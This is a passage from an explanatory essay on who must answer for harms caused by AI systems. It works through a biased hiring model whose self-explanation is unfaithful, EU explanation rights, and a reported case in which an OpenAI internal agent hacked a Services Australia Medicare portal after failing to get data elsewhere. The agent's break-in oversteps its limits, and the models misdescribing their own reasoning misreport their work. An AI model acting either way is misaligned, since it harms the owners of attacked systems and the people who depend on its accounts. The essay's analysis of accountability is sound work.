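He then imagines a crash involving a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tires that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. One may owe the victims an answer more urgently than the other, but neither Carol nor Dan can avoid answering by blaming the other.

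In the hiring case, the people who must answer would include the engineers, the manager who bought the system, whoever wrote its instructions, and the employee who approved the recommendation. They wouldn't include everyone whose writing helped train the model. Those people may have contributed to the bias, but posting something online doesn't normally oblige you to guard against unfair hiring.

That is still a long list. Kiener sees a dilemma here, because we can't in practice hold everyone on it answerable, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second half seems too strong to me, because the woman has good reason to start with the company, which chose to use the model, has the records and can give her another interview. Kiener suggests resolving the dilemma by having someone suitable *take* responsibility. That person was already answerable, so taking responsibility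 only gives others permission to hold them to it.

Large organizations had a similar problem long before AI. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether a group, such as a company, can be responsible as a whole.

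This seems right about who is responsible, but finding out what happened is harder when one of the participants is an AI model. An investigator can ask each clerk in a government office what they did and compare their answers. The model's account of its own part may be false, and no colleague watched it work who could give another account to compare.

### Who should have had control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather ask who should have prevented the harm. They say a machine has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, which is roughly what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. The people who design, make and regulate the machine have a duty to close the gap, and they are usually to blame for leaving it open even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

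On this account, the company may have been at fault before the woman applied, because it was using a model it hadn't checked for bias. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways to close a control gap, and the table shows how they apply to the hiring model.

| Way to close the gap | What it could mean for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Make the machine a moral agent | Probably impossible with current models |
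| Give people meaningful control over it | The reviewer can rerun a case with the names swapped and overrule the model |
| Build in safety barriers | The software hides names and stops if its recommendations start to favor one sex |
| Restrict how people use it | The company's rules forbid it from making final decisions |

This approach is more useful to the company than to the woman. If the company did everything it reasonably could and the model was biased anyway, nobody failed in their duty, and her rejection was an accident. She should still get an explanation and another interview, and Kiener explains why.

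Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, has since proposed replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two others, one about control that is in the wrong place and one about the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. A false machine explanation makes it even harder to identify who is to blame. If everyone believes that the man won because of his education, nobody will look for the person who skipped the test for bias.

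### The reviewer who believed the explanation

Suppose a human resources reviewer read "stronger education," saw that it was true, and approved the recommendation. She is to blame only if she knew or should have known that something was wrong.

The reviewer has a good excuse if the company told her that experts had tested the explanations and she saw too few cases to notice a pattern. Responsibility may then fall on someone else, such as whoever told her about tests that never took place. Her excuse is poor if her training covered unfaithful explanations, she could have rerun the case in a minute, and she had approved 40 recommendations that morning without rejecting one. Most reviewers will fall between these extremes. A company that gives a reviewer 30 seconds for each case should answer for her mistakes more than she does.

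Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that closing a responsibility gap often takes a human who is directly responsible for each decision. To be responsible, this reviewer needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, and the most suitable kind gives the system's *reasons*. The paper concentrates on cases where the reviewer and the system disagree. Suppose the reviewer prefers a woman for a job and the system recommends a man. The reviewer needs to know whether the system has picked up something she missed. If the system's reason is the man's education and the job advertisement asks for experience, the reviewer can confidently overrule it.

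But the explanation also has to be faithful. If the man's sex produced the recommendation, a reviewer who carefully weighs his education is checking a reason that made no difference. Since the credentials could justify either choice, the reviewer might well have approved the woman if the system had recommended her instead.

The model and the reviewer then reproduce the hiring case together, with the model supplying the bias and the reviewer a sincere, respectable justification. The reviewer is not confabulating if she says, "I approved him because of his education," but her reason doesn't explain why he won. She can check this by asking herself whether she would also have approved the opposite recommendation. If so, the model made the choice, even if the company's procedure assigns the decision to her.

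One solution is for the reviewer to rank the candidates before she sees the model's recommendation, so that she has her own judgment to compare with it when they differ. This takes longer, and a company that bought the model to save time may not ask for it.

### What the developer can't plead

Developers might use the research on unfaithful explanations as an excuse, arguing that everyone knows models misdescribe their own reasoning, so users rely on these explanations at their own risk. Barez and colleagues anticipate this argument in a statement on the possible harms of their work. They reply that wider awareness makes the problem a foreseeable risk, which gives developers more obligations, including telling users that explanations may be unfaithful and building models that explain themselves more accurately.

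A developer who knows that some of a system's explanations are inaccurate can't call the resulting harm unforeseeable, just as someone who sells a ladder knowing that one rung in 50 breaks can't call a fall unforeseeable. Warnings help, and Barez and colleagues compare them to the notices that chatbots may make mistakes. But a warning protects people only if they can act on it. A reviewer who reads "explanations may be inaccurate" and has no way to rerun a case can only trust the explanation or ignore it. The developer should either give her a way to check the explanation or not present it as the reason for the recommendation.

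Awareness also counts against the company and the reviewer. Avoiding the warning wouldn't excuse them, just as leaving the summary of past decisions unopened doesn't excuse the manager. Barez and colleagues leave the details of legal liability to future research.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, are more optimistic about using a model's explanations to hold people to account. They define accountability in the standard way, as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgment. They treat the AI system as a stand-in for the person giving the account, without claiming that it is a moral agent. They think even an after-the-fact explanation can be useful evidence, because it can help investigators trace harmful behavior to the training data.

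They tested this by further training three small models on social norms about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned from examples that followed the norms and another from examples that broke them. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, some of them about an administrator who discovers that an unqualified person got a job through favoritism. The models trained on norm-breaking examples tended to justify their choices by self-interest, although changing the instructions could override this.

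This is good evidence that explanations can reveal what developers did to a model. But the researchers had controlled the training and compared many explanations, and one explanation of one hiring decision reveals much less. They also say that a forum judges the account it receives rather than hidden processes inside the system. Courts rely on what people tell them, but they check it, as the Supreme Court did when it compared the jurors that prosecutors had struck with those they had kept. A forum that accepted "his education" without checking would have no answer for the woman.

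### Asking more of a machine than of a person

If we hold people to account even when they confabulate, it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue against holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people, whose decisions are also opaque. They note that we usually accept explanations that cite a person's reasons, without asking what happened in their brain, and they think similar explanations should often be enough for algorithms.

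Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, reply that a higher standard is justified in some situations, including some in automated transport. Transport is a good example. If a driver says, "I didn't see the stop sign," we know roughly what went wrong because we also rely on sight. But if a self-driving car misreads a stop sign because of a sticker, being told that "it didn't recognize the sign" won't help the engineers prevent the next crash.

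Hiring looks more like a case for the single standard, since managers and models both give reasons like "he had the better degree". But a model is easier to test than a manager, and there are two other differences. We can question the manager again, ask for an apology and watch for changes, whereas the woman may get nothing from the model beyond its explanation. The same model may also assess thousands of applicants, so a bias that would affect 20 of one manager's decisions could affect the decisions on all of those applicants.

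Veluwenkamp and Hindriks add that we may forgive certain flaws in people because they are part of being human, but not in machines that could have been built without them.

If a company has to prove why its model chose the man, but only has to ask a manager for their reasons, it may go back to using managers whose bias nobody measures. The woman would then be no better off. This is the strongest objection to the double standard, which is easier to defend if we also expect more of managers, for example by making them write down their criteria first and by reviewing their records.

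### European rights to an explanation

If the woman lives in the European Union, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act may entitle her to an explanation from the company. The article applies when an organization uses certain high-risk AI systems, including many hiring systems, to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The organization must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

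Under the original timetable, this right would have applied from August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for hiring systems is December 2, 2027. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it isn't in the chapter that contains those duties. But it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it would be risky for the woman to rely on it before December 2027.

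The other rule is already in force. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually* applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, because the customer couldn't understand it, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

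A model's own account is unlikely to satisfy this ruling, because "his education" doesn't identify the principle that the model actually applied. The swap test comes much closer to satisfying it. In the invented results, the woman's file won 20 of 100 runs under a woman's name and 70 of 100 under a man's. She could easily understand those numbers and see from them what made the difference.

The company might argue that the ruling doesn't apply because a human reviewer made the decision, but that argument may fail if the reviewer approves almost everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

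The model's account wouldn't satisfy Article 86 by itself either, since it can't show whether the reviewer compared the files or only clicked a button. The company could try to comply by writing that the reviewer relied on the man's education, but that might be accurate about the reviewer and still mislead the woman about why she lost. Neither rule expressly covers explanations that a model writes about itself, so courts will have to decide how much weight to give them.

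### The Medicare breach

A real case shows how people answer for an AI agent when nobody doubts that it did wrong. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on November 23.

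The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked the portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

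OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It told Services Australia on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his appearance before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney with an apology. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

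The inquiry didn't have to rely on the agent's account of its motives, since OpenAI had found the breach in its own records. Kwon called the breach accidental, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to happen. On Matthias's argument, that might leave a gap in responsibility. But on Kiener's, OpenAI owes Australia an answer even if the breach was bad luck, because anyone who releases an agent onto the internet has an obligation to guard against break-ins. Kwon's testimony included much of what Kiener thinks the lorry driver owes. He acknowledged the company's part, explained what had happened and promised to do better. Because he answered for the whole company, the inquiry didn't have to decide which of its engineers was responsible.

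Running an agent with fewer safeguards and a route to government websites also looks like a control gap, and it existed before June 19. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. Kwon said this let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That warning came much faster, but the hack still happened, so the alarm limited the damage without closing the gap.

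The delay in telling Australia is easier to judge than the breach, because it involved only people and they knew what had happened. Kwon told the inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why it hadn't contacted ministers, he said he thought people had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to speak to technical staff.

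Both reasons may be true, since they answer different questions. But Kwon was explaining his colleagues' motives weeks afterwards, and we would expect a careful company to give these reasons. The company's internal messages from August would be better evidence of why it waited. Neither reason excuses the delay, and Kwon didn't claim that either did. He told the inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to warn people with partial information.

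He also sensibly suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. Services Australia has to answer for a portal that an agent could break into and an inbox that nobody was watching closely. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. But the portal's weakness doesn't reduce what OpenAI has to answer for, just as Dan's tires don't excuse Carol.

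At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. It was also considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The breach has strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. The EU already has a reporting duty, separate from the right to an explanation. According to Fortune (2026), Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If a 15-day limit had applied in Australia from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 27, two weeks before it sent the email.
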